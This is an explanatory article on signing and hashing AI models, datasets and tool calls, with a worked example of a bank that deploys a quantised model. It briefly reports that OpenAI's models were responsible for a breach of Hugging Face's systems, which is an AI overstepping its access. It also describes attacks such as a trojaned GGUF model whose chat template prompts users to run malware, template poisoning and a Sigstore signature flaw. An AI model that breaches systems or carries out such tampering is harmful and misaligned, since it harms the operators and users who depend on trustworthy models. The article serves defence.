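# Cryptographic provenance for AI models, datasets and tool calls

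## What it means to know where an AI artefact came from

Cryptographic provenance is the use of hashes, digital signatures and signed permissions to check where a digital object came from and whether anyone has altered it. Programmers have long used these methods to distribute software, and browsers use them to recognise websites. AI developers now apply them to models, datasets, configuration files and tool definitions (the name, description and input format by which a developer presents a tool to a model). These are all artefacts, meaning things that people store and pass on as bytes. Signed permissions extend the idea to actions, so that a company can check whether anyone had authorised a payment that a model requested.

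The people who run a model have rarely made it themselves, and the software around it was written by many different people. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system in production. The projects pulled in 11,508 packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code in total.

### A bank and its model

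Suppose a bank wants a model to process suppliers' invoices. The model's history begins with data providers, the websites and archives whose text is used in training. A trainer, here an AI lab, turns the text into a model and releases its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The lab is also the publisher, because the release goes out in its name. It uploads the files to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download them.

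The model has 30 billion weights at 16 bits each, so its files total 60 gigabytes. A volunteer (the quantiser), who has no connection to the lab, rounds every weight to 4 bits and uploads the result, about 15 gigabytes, from a separate account. The bank downloads this 4-bit copy because it runs on cheaper hardware. The bank then fine-tunes the copy (trains it further) on its own past invoices. Finally, it connects the model to a payment tool, so that when the model outputs an amount and an account number, the bank's systems move the money.

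The bank runs all this on its own servers, so it is the host as well as the fine-tuner. Many firms would instead hire a cloud company, which would then control the model's inputs, tools and hardware. The user is a clerk in the accounts department. The clerk is using weights that differ from the ones the lab released, and the bank has never dealt with the lab.

### Hashes, signatures and the things people build from them

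A cryptographic hash function turns a string of bits of any length into a fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line configuration file or the bank's 15 gigabytes. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists the properties that make a digest useful as an identifier. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same digest as a given one. Collision resistance, which is more demanding, means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest.

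The difficulty of substituting a harmful file depends on how much freedom the attacker has. Someone who wants to swap the quantiser's published file for a poisoned one has to match a digest that is already fixed, which requires a second preimage. A dishonest quantiser can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one, adjust both until their digests match, show reviewers the harmless file and ship the other. This requires only a collision, which takes less computation to find. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* puts the expected collision strength at half the output length, so about 128 bits for SHA-256, or some 2^128 attempts, which is still far more than anyone can carry out.

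A digest involves no secret, so anyone can compute one for any file. A digital signature adds a party. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes a scheme with three operations, which in shorthand are:

```
KeyGen()            →  private key sk, public key pk
Sign(sk, M)         →  signature s
Verify(pk, M, s)    →  accept or reject
```

The signer generates the pair of keys once, keeps sk secret and shares pk. Signing combines sk with the message M. Verifying needs only pk, the message and the signature, and it fails if M has changed by even a single bit or if a different private key made the signature. Two of the families that NIST approves, RSA and ECDSA, work on the digest of M instead of M itself, so when M is a model, the signer signs 32 bytes instead of 15 gigabytes. Collisions matter so much because a signature on one file is equally valid for any other file with the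 same digest.

Verification ties a message to a key, and a key is just a number. As NIST notes, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. The usual remedy is a certificate, which states a public key and its owner and is signed by a certification authority, a party whose job is to check such claims. The verifier must already hold the authority's public key, so verification ultimately depends on a key that the verifier trusts for other reasons. Authorities can also fail. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, recall that the 2011 hack of one authority, DigiNotar, led to public append-only logs of every certificate issued. These transparency logs let the real owner of a name notice a false certificate, but do not stop an authority from issuing one.

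All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from a public one, or forge a signature without the private key. NIST warned in 2023 that its approved signature schemes would probably not withstand a large quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms but said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. Those standards include signature schemes with the same three operations, so a publisher that has to change schemes will need new keys and signatures, but the definitions here will still apply.

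A Merkle tree lets one digest stand for a long list. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the version that certificate logs use. With four entries, d0 to d3, which could be four files or four training documents, it looks like this:

```
              root
            /      \
         h01        h23
        /   \      /   \
      h0    h1   h2    h3
      |     |    |     |
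      d0    d1   d2    d3
```

Each hash in the bottom row is the digest of a byte set to 0 followed by one entry, so h2 = H(0 ‖ d2), where ‖ means joining end to end. Each hash above it is the digest of a byte set to 1 followed by its two children, so h23 = H(1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3) and root = H(1 ‖ h01 ‖ h23). The different leading bytes prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry.

Suppose someone holds only the root and wants proof that d2 is on the list. The inclusion proof consists of two digests, h3 and h01. The verifier hashes d2 to get h2, combines it with h3 to get h23, combines h01 with h23, and compares the result with the root. If they match, d2 was in the list, and the verifier has seen none of the other entries. The proof grows very slowly with the list. For a million entries, it takes at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The proof doesn't provide a reason to trust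 the root, so the keepers of such lists sign their roots.

Finally, an attestation is a signed statement about an artefact or a running system. The bank's quantiser might sign one that gives the digest of the 4-bit file, the digest of the lab's original, and the name and version of the conversion program. The bank would check the signature, check that the first digest matches the file it downloaded, and then decide whether to believe the quantiser. The mathematics doesn't help with that decision, because the quantiser can sign a false statement as easily as a true one.

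### Five claims that people run together

When someone calls a model "verified", they may mean any of these:

- Integrity: the bytes are unaltered.
- Authenticity: a named party published them.
- Provenance, in the narrow sense: they were made in a stated way, from stated inputs.
- Authorisation: somebody with the right to do so permitted an action.
- Good behaviour: the model does what its users want and does no harm.

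A file can have integrity without being authentic. If an impostor publishes a page that looks like the quantiser's, the bank can download the file, compute its digest and find that it matches the one printed on the page. The match shows only that the impostor's file arrived undamaged.

Now suppose the file is genuine and the lab signed it with the right key. The accompanying model card (a document in which publishers describe their models) lists only licensed text as training data, but an engineer had also added a scraped archive. The signature is authentic even though the account of how the model was made is false. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that users have to take model cards at face value, because no proof comes with them. The bank also cannot easily catch the lie by repeating the training. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that trainers cannot reproduce a trained model bit for bit,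 so a matching hash does not show whether the procedure in the attestation produced the model.

A model's history, however complete, does not determine who may move the bank's money. Every record could be true, from the first training document to the bank's own fine-tuning, and the model could still send €40,000 when the clerk may approve payments of only up to €1,000.

The fourth gap appears when the payment is permitted. The model pays €800 to an approved supplier, well within the limit, for an invoice that the bank had settled the week before. The invoice is paid twice even though every signature and permission is valid.

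Of the five claims, a later one can hold without an earlier one. For example, a bank could give a model of unknown origin a narrow payment permission, which would be valid even though granting it might be unwise.

### Where attackers have struck

Meiklejohn and colleagues sort the known attacks by mapping AI development onto a standard diagram of the software supply chain. Training data correspond to some of a program's dependencies, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the program that users install.

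There is at least one documented case of tampering with a training run. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance had confirmed an intern meddled with its model training. The scale of the damage is uncertain. Rogelberg's headline put it at $10 million, but ByteDance, in a statement quoted by Futurism, said the damage was limited to a research project of its commercial technology team and did not affect its large models. The South China Morning Post reported that the company later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The attacker's position matters more here than the sum, because an insider who alters a training run leaves behind a model that the company may then sign in good faith.

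Attackers also exploit dependencies. Researchers have shown how to poison the web data that developers collect to train models. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in early 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to models, and used it to steal cloud credentials. A stranger with a leaked account token can also upload files under the account owner's name.

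Attackers can also target the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a July 2026 intrusion that began when the hub's processing software executed code hidden in a malicious dataset. The attacker then harvested credentials and entered several internal clusters, though Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported OpenAI's announcement that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The cause hardly matters to a downloader, because any intruder with enough access to a hub could replace both a file and the digest shown beside it.

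In most of the recorded cases the victim downloads the wrong thing, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. In May 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the model card of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter almost word for word and told users to run a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the function that fetched the malware had the name of a checksum test. HiddenLayer published SHA-256 digests of the malicious files so that defenders could search for them, since a digest identifies malware as well as it identifies a real model.

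The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign the firm Pluto Security uncovered that autumn. Thirty-one Hugging Face repositories posed as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it.

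The case most similar to the bank's involves GGUF, the usual format for sharing models that people run on their own machines. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious GGUF models. An uploader called Mir2k had appended a Windows trojan to two of them, after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that model-loading programs don't process. Mir2k later rewrote the chat templates, the small scripts that assemble a conversation into the model's input text, so that the model's output would include a request to run the command that unpacks the trojan. A digest of the whole file covers the appended bytes, so a bank that compared digests would have found that they matched even though the file contained the trojan.

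The attacks are real and inexpensive to carry out, but nobody has a good figure for the damage. Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, though Düzgün counted only GGUF models. Download counts are poor evidence of harm. The fake Privacy Filter showed about 244,000 downloads, a number HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. The Qwen2 impostor showed 28,412, but the campaign's main wallet held only an estimated $5,000.

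| Point in the bank's chain | Recorded case | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data and software that go into the model or run beside it | Backdoored LiteLLM release, 2026 | Provenance |
| The lab's training run | ByteDance intern, 2024 | Provenance |
| Upload to the hub | Leaked account tokens | Authenticity |
| The hub | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 (no public model known to be altered) | Integrity, had the intruder changed a file |
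| The bank's choice of download | Fake Privacy Filter and Qwen2 repositories, 2026 | Authenticity |
| The bank's choice of download | Mir2k's GGUF files, 2026 | Good behaviour |

Model signatures address only some of these rows. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using them with a public log to protect against altered uploads and compromised hubs. Google, which released a model-signing library with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, says its guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy to begin with.

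## Identifying a model by the hashes of its files

A model release is usually a folder of files. In 2025 Hugging Face capped files at 50 gigabytes and recommended pieces of about 20, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), so the lab would split its 60-gigabyte model into at least three files of weights. It would also upload a configuration file that sets out the shape of the network, a tokenizer (the table for cutting text into the units that the model reads) and a chat template. Anyone who wants to know whether they have the lab's model must check every file and confirm that the files belong together.

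### Why a model needs a manifest

The lab could pack everything into one archive and publish a single digest, as publishers of operating systems do. But as Red Hat points out, a one-line correction to the configuration file would change the digest of the whole archive, so the lab would have to sign and distribute all 60 gigabytes again. A user who needed only the tokenizer would have to download the rest to check it. A program can feed a hash function a megabyte at a time, so Red Hat overstates the problem when it adds that checking a large archive means loading all of it into memory.

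The lab could instead sign each file separately, but then an attacker could mix genuine files from different versions. Suppose the lab finds a flaw in its chat template and fixes it in version 2. An attacker could serve the new weights with the old template. Every file would pass its signature check, although the lab never released that combination.

A manifest solves both problems. It lists each file's path and digest, and the publisher signs the list once. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, adopted for this purpose. When the configuration file changes, the lab hashes that file again, replaces one line of the manifest and signs the new list. Users download only the file that changed.

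The main tool for making and checking these manifests comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. According to its documentation, *model_signing*, the tool first verifies the signature on the publisher's manifest. It then hashes the files on the user's disk to build a second manifest and compares the two.

### A three-file example

Real files are too long to show, so suppose that each of a model's three files contains a single character. The tool goes through the folder in alphabetical order of full path, as Meiklejohn and colleagues specify, and hashes each file with SHA-256. The digests below are real, though cut to their first and last eight hexadecimal digits:

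```
path                contents   digest
config.json         a          ca978112…afee48bb
model.safetensors   2          d4735e3a…ec13ab35
tokenizer.json      b          3e23e816…d59c009d
```

The order of the files in a manifest has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, two people could list the same files in different orders and get manifests with different digests, and a signature on one would not verify for the other.

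Now someone changes the byte in the weights file from the character 2 to the character 3. In the usual encoding these differ by a single bit. The manifest becomes:

```
config.json         a          ca978112…afee48bb
model.safetensors   3          4e074085…29b49fce   ← differs
tokenizer.json      b          3e23e816…d59c009d
```

The comparison fails and shows that the weights file has changed. It doesn't show how large or serious the change was, because the new digest bears no resemblance to the old one. A copy quantised in good faith, with every weight rounded, would fail in the same way as a poisoned one.

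The manifest also reveals changes that leave every digest intact. If someone swaps the contents of the configuration file and the tokenizer, the same three digests appear, but two of them are beside the wrong paths. If someone removes a file, the manifest has a line with no matching file. Red Hat signed the folder of a small IBM model, granite-3.2-2b-instruct, and then deleted its configuration file, and the tool reported a signature mismatch.

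IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, tells users to check that they haven't added, removed or modified any files before they verify the signature. It also tells them to download the weights with Git LFS, an extension for large files, because a plain copy of the repository can contain small placeholders instead of the weights. A failed check therefore often means that a download was incomplete or that there is a stray file, and users who see many harmless failures may learn to ignore them.

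### Large files and the cost of hashing

SHA-256 works through its input block by block, and each step needs the result of the one before. A computer with 128 processor cores can therefore use only one of them on a long file. Meiklejohn and colleagues get round this by cutting the file into chunks C1 to Cn, of 1 gigabyte each by default, and computing

```
digest = H( H(C1) ‖ H(C2) ‖ … ‖ H(Cn) )
```

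The program splits the bank's 15-gigabyte file into 15 chunks. Separate cores hash the chunks at the same time, and the program joins the 15 digests into a 480-byte string and hashes that. If one byte in the seventh chunk changes, H(C7) changes, which changes the string and therefore the final digest.

This digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, and a different chunk size would change it again. A digest therefore identifies a file only together with the method that produced it. The current version of the tool differs from the paper. By default, it computes one ordinary digest per file, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. It can also cut files into 1-gigabyte pieces and give each piece its own line in the manifest. This makes the manifest longer, but a failed check then shows which piece is damaged.

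Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the chunked method on a machine with 128 virtual processors (AMD EPYC 7B13) and 240 gigabytes of memory. The last column is size divided by time.

| Model | Size (GB) | Time to hash (s) | Rate (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| gemma-7b | 48 | 1.73 | 28 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1.2 |

Mixtral is between five and six times the size of gemma-7b but took 91 times as long because of how the machine uses memory. Linux keeps recently used files in spare memory, so the program could read the smaller models from there. It had to read models larger than 240 gigabytes from disk, and the disk's speed limited how fast it could run. Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that a different hash function would make little difference.

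The figures for small models therefore overstate hashing speed. A bank that loads its model from a cold disk should expect a speed closer to those at the bottom of the table, or about 13 seconds for 15 gigabytes. That is still a short time for a check that runs once per download. Even for a 1-terabyte file, hashing took 800 seconds, compared with 4,151 seconds to save the file. Making and logging a signature added only about half a second, and checking one added about 6 milliseconds.

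### Hashing on the GPU

A thirteen-second delay matters more to a company that starts and stops copies of a model all day. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that hashes models and datasets on the GPU, the processor that runs the model, as they arrive in its memory. Some modern servers move weights straight from storage to the GPU, so a check on the CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor, would require sending the data there first.

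A GPU runs thousands of small tasks at once, so Sentry needs a hash that splits into independent pieces. One of its two constructions is a Merkle tree, as in the transparency logs described earlier. Sentry divides the model's weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and each GPU thread hashes one block. The threads then combine the digests round by round up to the root. The largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested, GPT2-XL, takes up about 8.6 gigabytes, or roughly a million blocks, and the threads combine their digests into one in 21 rounds.

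A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one contiguous block before hashing would double the memory the model needs. Sentry can instead use a lookup table to read the layers where they are, which requires 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL. It can also produce a digest for each layer. This is slower for models with many layers, but it lets someone who fine-tuned only the last few layers show that the others are unchanged.

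The other construction is a lattice hash, which replaces the tree with a sum:

```
LtHash(M1, …, Mk) = h(M1) + h(M2) + … + h(Mk)   (mod q),   q = 2^d
```

Here M1 to Mk are the blocks, and h is an ordinary hash function whose output is treated as a row of n numbers of d bits each. Rows are added number by number, and any overflow beyond d bits is discarded. Sentry uses 32 numbers of 16 bits, or 64 bytes. With rows of two 16-bit numbers, for example, (65530, 12) + (10, 7) = (4, 19), because 65,540 exceeds 2^16 by 4.

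Block hashes add up to the same total in any order, so an attacker could rearrange a model's blocks of weights without changing the total. To prevent this, Sentry joins each block's position to its contents before hashing the block.

The same property is useful for datasets because developers shuffle training data and often mix several sources. Each provider signs the lattice hash of its own dataset. As shuffled batches reach the GPU, Sentry hashes every record and adds the hash to a running total for that record's provider. After one full pass, each total should equal the hash that the provider signed. A provider who withdraws a record can subtract that record's hash from the old total instead of hashing the dataset again.

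An attacker can get past a check on the sum by finding a set of altered records whose hashes add up to the right total, without having to find two records with the same hash. The security of the scheme therefore depends heavily on the length of the digests. The totals are also complete only at the end of the first pass, when the model has already trained on every record, including any false ones. A developer who finds a mismatch has to discard that training.

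Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry was, at best, 269 times faster than a CPU baseline for models and 180 times faster for datasets. The model figure comes from GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a hash function for which the CPU had no special instructions. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs accelerate in hardware, Sentry was between 1.1 and 30 times faster on the same GPU. The dataset figure covers only hashing and checking. Over the whole process of loading and preparing data, Sentry was up to 27 times faster on a set of 50,000 images and up to 10 times faster on a set of 40,000 texts.

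The baseline also hashed each model sequentially. Meiklejohn and colleagues had already shown that a CPU with many cores can hash 16 gigabytes a second or more by working on chunks in parallel, so a comparison with their method would probably have shown a smaller gap. A GPU also can't hash bytes faster than the disk supplies them. Sentry's more lasting advantage is that the host has to read the weights into the GPU anyway, so hashing them on arrival saves a separate read. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to large models, because GPT2-XL has only 1.6 billion weights, about a twentieth of the 30 billion in the bank's model.

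### Checking at download and checking at load

The bank downloads its model once but may load it hundreds of times in the following year. A check at download catches problems that arose on the hub or in transit, but not those that arise later on the bank's own disk. An intruder might alter the weights, a failing drive might corrupt them, or an administrator might restore last year's version by mistake. Checking the files at every load catches all of these.

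Where the weights are hashed matters as well as when. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how weights can be changed even if the host checks them immediately before loading. The CPU hashes the weights in its own memory and, if they pass, copies them to the GPU. Someone with access to the connection or to the GPU's memory can then change them, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory detects changes made before that point, but a later change will go unnoticed until the next check.

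Gan and Ghodsi assume that the software doing the check can be trusted. Spoczynski and Melara object that an attacker who controls the machine could replace that software with a program that approves everything. They propose running the check in memory isolated by TDX, a hardware feature of Intel processors, so that the hardware can provide evidence of which code ran. Extending that protection to the GPU depended on another Intel feature that was not yet available when they wrote.

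*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler check that worked in a real training run, in which volunteers around the world helped train a 32-billion-weight model. A central cluster updated the weights and sent each new version, about 62 gigabytes, through relay servers to the volunteers' machines in an average of 14 minutes. Each machine assembled the files from pieces, computed the SHA-256 digest of the result and compared it with a reference digest from the central cluster.

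If the digests differed, the machine discarded the weights and waited for the next version, since a second download would probably have been out of date by the time it finished. Volunteers had a reason to care about a mismatch because the project ran a separate test on the text they submitted and could penalise anyone who had used the wrong weights.

The reference digest travelled through the same relay servers as the weights, so a dishonest relay could have replaced both, just as an intruder on a hub could. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore ran only relays they trusted. They note that a way to verify each piece separately would have let volunteers pass weights directly to one another, because each machine could then test pieces from strangers on arrival. They decided against direct sharing, partly because it would have exposed the volunteers' network addresses.

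### Which files count as the model

A manifest protects only the files it lists. Maruseac and colleagues intend the OpenSSF format to cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and even datasets as one unit. But by default the tool leaves out the internal files of the version-control program Git, and Sigstore lets the signer exclude other files that do not affect the model's behaviour or that the signer does not plan to distribute.

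The example in the documentation excludes README.md, which on Hugging Face is the model card. If the lab left it out, an attacker could rewrite the licence or the description of the training data, and the check would still succeed. The exclusion is defensible, since publishers often correct model cards and the model runs the same without them. But a reader who sees "verified" at the top of the page will reasonably assume that it covers the model card too.

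Sentry's model digest covers even less, only the weights as they lie in GPU memory. Mir2k's file had a trojan appended after the last block of weights. If someone added such a trojan to a genuine model, a digest of the whole file would change, but a digest of the loaded weights would not, because the extra bytes never reach the GPU.

The files around a model's weights can change what users see as much as the weights can. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested fifteen models by altering the templates, scripts and configuration files that prepare a model's input and format its output. Users would have seen different answers even though every weight was intact. Signing only the weights or the software packages did not stop this. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs did stop it, because any change to a template or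 configuration file then makes the check fail.

Arif and colleagues say that people rarely sign whole bundles on open model hubs, where developers treat templates and configuration files as ordinary code that anyone may edit. Even a signature that covers the whole bundle detects only changes made after signing.

The bank fine-tunes the weights, writes a template for invoices and adds code that passes the model's output to the payment tool. After these changes, the folder matches neither the lab's manifest nor the quantiser's, so the bank needs to make its own when the system is ready for use. That manifest needs to cover the weights, the template, the configuration and the surrounding code. If it lists only the weights, an employee can change how the model reads every bill by editing one line of the invoice template, and the check at load will still succeed.

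## What a publisher's signature on a model proves

A manifest shows that a folder of files matches a list. To learn who wrote the list, the bank needs a signature on it and a reason to connect the signing key with the publisher. Publishers have usually signed with a private key that they must guard for years. With Sigstore, the signer instead uses a key for a few minutes, and a public log keeps a lasting record of its use.

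### Signing with a ten-minute certificate

Suppose a release engineer at the lab wants to sign the 60-gigabyte model. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the procedure, which in the shorthand used earlier is:

```
log in                               →  token tok, naming the account id
KeyGen()                             →  private key sk, public key pk
Sign(sk, id)                         →  proof p that the signer holds sk
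send tok, pk, p to the authority     →  certificate: "pk belongs to id"
Sign(sk, manifest)                   →  signature s
send digest, s, certificate to log   →  inclusion proof
```

The engineer logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which returns a short-lived token that names the account. The signing tool generates a new key pair and signs the account name with the private key to prove that whoever is requesting the certificate holds that key. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and the signature, then issues a certificate for the public key, typically valid for 10 minutes.

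The tool then signs the manifest and sends the details to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry to its Merkle tree and returns the digests that prove the entry is there. The engineer publishes all this evidence in one file, called a bundle, beside the model, and no longer needs the private key.

The signer can also be a program. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training software obtain the certificate and sign the model, under an identity that belongs to the training job. Nobody then has to remember to sign, and there is less time for someone to alter the files before signing.

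### Verifying the signature

To verify the model, the bank gives the tool the files, the bundle, the identity it expects and the identity provider that should have vouched for it. The tool then checks that:

1. Fulcio issued the certificate.
2. The certificate names the expected identity and provider.
3. The signature on the manifest verifies with the certificate's public key.
4. The inclusion proof leads to a root that the log signed.
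5. A trusted timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
6. The files on disk match the manifest.

The bank trusts Fulcio because of a root of trust that five keyholders signed in 2021 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

The bank has to supply the expected identity because anyone with an email account can get a valid certificate. An impostor could sign a poisoned model under a personal address, and every check except the second would succeed. A valid signature alone would show the bank only that somebody had signed the model. For Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore tells users to require one particular IBM account and IBM's own login service. The bank should get these details from somewhere other than the model's page on the hub, because an intruder could edit that page.

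The bank may verify the model a year after the certificate expired, so it needs a timestamp to confirm that the certificate was valid when the engineer used it. Verifiers ordinarily reject expired certificates. Without timestamps, Sigstore explains, publishers would need certificates that last months or years and would have to re-sign their files periodically. If the bank instead accepted expired certificates without evidence of the signing time, someone who had kept or stolen the private key could go on signing new models with it.

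The log also used to provide the timestamp. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the new version does not, so signers get timestamps from a separate service. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that will not sign to the new log unless such a service is available.

A recent flaw shows how much depends on the timestamp. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a way to keep using an expired certificate forever. It involves Ed25519, a common signature scheme based on points on a curve. A signature is a pair (R, S), and a verifier accepts it on message M under public key A if

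```
S·B = R + H(R ‖ A ‖ M)·A
```

where B is a fixed point. The curve has an identity point, which behaves like zero in addition. If A is that point, the last term vanishes whatever the message is. The pair with R equal to the identity and S equal to 0 then satisfies the equation for every M, so one 64-byte signature is valid for every possible message.

Sigstore accepted this point as a public key. An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for it and have the signature timestamped within the ten minutes. Sigstore's timestamps cover the signature, which in this case never changes, so the same timestamp would also work for a model the attacker made years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Chainguard notes that neither the curve's behaviour nor the timestamping was broken on its own.

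### The OpenSSF format and its keys

The OpenSSF Model Signing format separates the question of what to sign from the question of whose key to trust. A signature file holds the manifest, the signature and whatever the verifier needs to check it. The file sits beside the model, so the same format works for any kind of model. Maruseac and colleagues list several kinds of key that a publisher may use, and each requires the user to have something different in advance:

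| How the publisher signs | What the user must already have |
|---|---|
| Sigstore | The expected identity and its provider |
| Certificate from a company's or commercial authority | The authority's root certificate, and a way to recognise the publisher's own |
| Self-signed certificate | That certificate |
| Bare key pair | The public key |

IBM switched from Sigstore to certificates with Granite 5.0. It instructs users to fetch the root certificate of DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and to check that the tool prints three specified fingerprints (digests of the certificates). A valid chain back to DigiCert's root could belong to any of its many customers, so users need the fingerprints to identify IBM as the signer, just as they need the expected identity in Sigstore.

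The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, ranks signing practices by how much they cover. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out three maturity levels:

- Basic artefact integrity: a signature binds the model's files to the signer.
- Signature chaining and lineage: signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from.
- Structured attestations and policy integration: signed statements describe how the publisher made the model and what properties it has, so that a company's software can accept or reject it automatically.

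A company at the top level might block any model whose attestation lists untrusted training data. The OpenSSF tool was still at the bottom level when CoSAI wrote, because the project had not yet added signed provenance, though it hoped to in later releases.

### Which publishers sign

NVIDIA has gone further than other publishers in signing its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, then run the tool to check the signature. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three files, so a careful customer would get the certificate once from another source and keep it.

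IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* says that the company also signed all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. But IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

The evidence for Kaggle, Google's model hub, is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. It calls this an experiment but also lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format. HiddenLayer, which helped write the format, says Kaggle is "actively adopting" it. Neither source shows that signing is routine there.

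There seems to be no public count of signed models, but the named adopters are few compared with the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned on Hugging Face. A publisher's signature also protects only the users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that publishers sign models, but that verifying a model when a server downloads it is still manual. Kubernetes is software for running programs across many servers. Red Hat ships an add-on for it that checks signatures before a program starts, but only if an administrator has labelled the program for checking.

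### Why someone has to watch the log

Suppose an attacker steals the engineer's login token. Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio treats a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, so Fulcio issues a certificate in the engineer's name. The attacker signs a poisoned model, and Rekor records the signature like any other. When the bank verifies the model, every check succeeds.

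Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, has the same limit. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for the bank's web address, browsers accept it, and the bank finds out only by searching the log for its own name. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a log entry doesn't mean the certificate is good.

The log does force the attacker to leave a public record, because the bank's tool rejects a bundle without an inclusion proof. The log also makes it harder to give one customer a poisoned version of a model while everyone else gets the real one.

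Only the lab can recognise a false log entry, because only the lab knows which models it meant to sign. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says signers should monitor the use of their identities. It also calls for checks that the log's operator hasn't removed old entries or shown different people different versions of the log. Anyone can run these consistency checks, and Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* points to a free tool that monitors identities and checks consistency.

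The new version of the log has no search index, so a lab can no longer look up its own name and has to go through the entries in bulk. NVIDIA describes features of the new version that reduce this work, such as a new log each year and storage as plain files that are easy to copy.

Even a lab that monitors the log closely learns of a false signature only after it has been made. If the lab checks once a day, users could download the poisoned model for most of a day before anyone notices. Companies that sign with ordinary certificates, as NVIDIA and now IBM do, may have no log entries to monitor, because that method doesn't require them. Someone who stole such a company's private key could sign models without leaving a public trace.

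### Whether it is too early to sign

Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the most reasonable case against their proposal to be that open models have more urgent problems than their supply chain, that the tools change too fast to build on, and that any workable protection costs too much.

Signing adds only half a second to hashing, and verification adds only 6 milliseconds. Most of the half-second is spent waiting for the log. The half-second was about a third of the total time for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. These measurements don't include the time and attention people spend on tasks such as keeping a list of trusted identities and deciding what to do when a check fails.

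They respond to the worry about changing tools by arguing that hubs should adopt signing first, because hubs are more stable than the software people use to train models. IBM has since changed its signing method and Sigstore has moved timestamps out of its log, which partly supports the sceptics. These changes are a nuisance, but a publisher can re-sign a model in less time than it takes to upload it.

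Software developers often raise a different objection, that a signature adds nothing to their existing protections. They connect to the package registry securely, the registry publishes a digest of each file, and their projects record the digests they expect. Nesbitt concedes that a signature ordinarily adds almost nothing visible. But a recorded digest shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer recorded it. If an attacker had already replaced the file, the developer has recorded the digest of the replacement.

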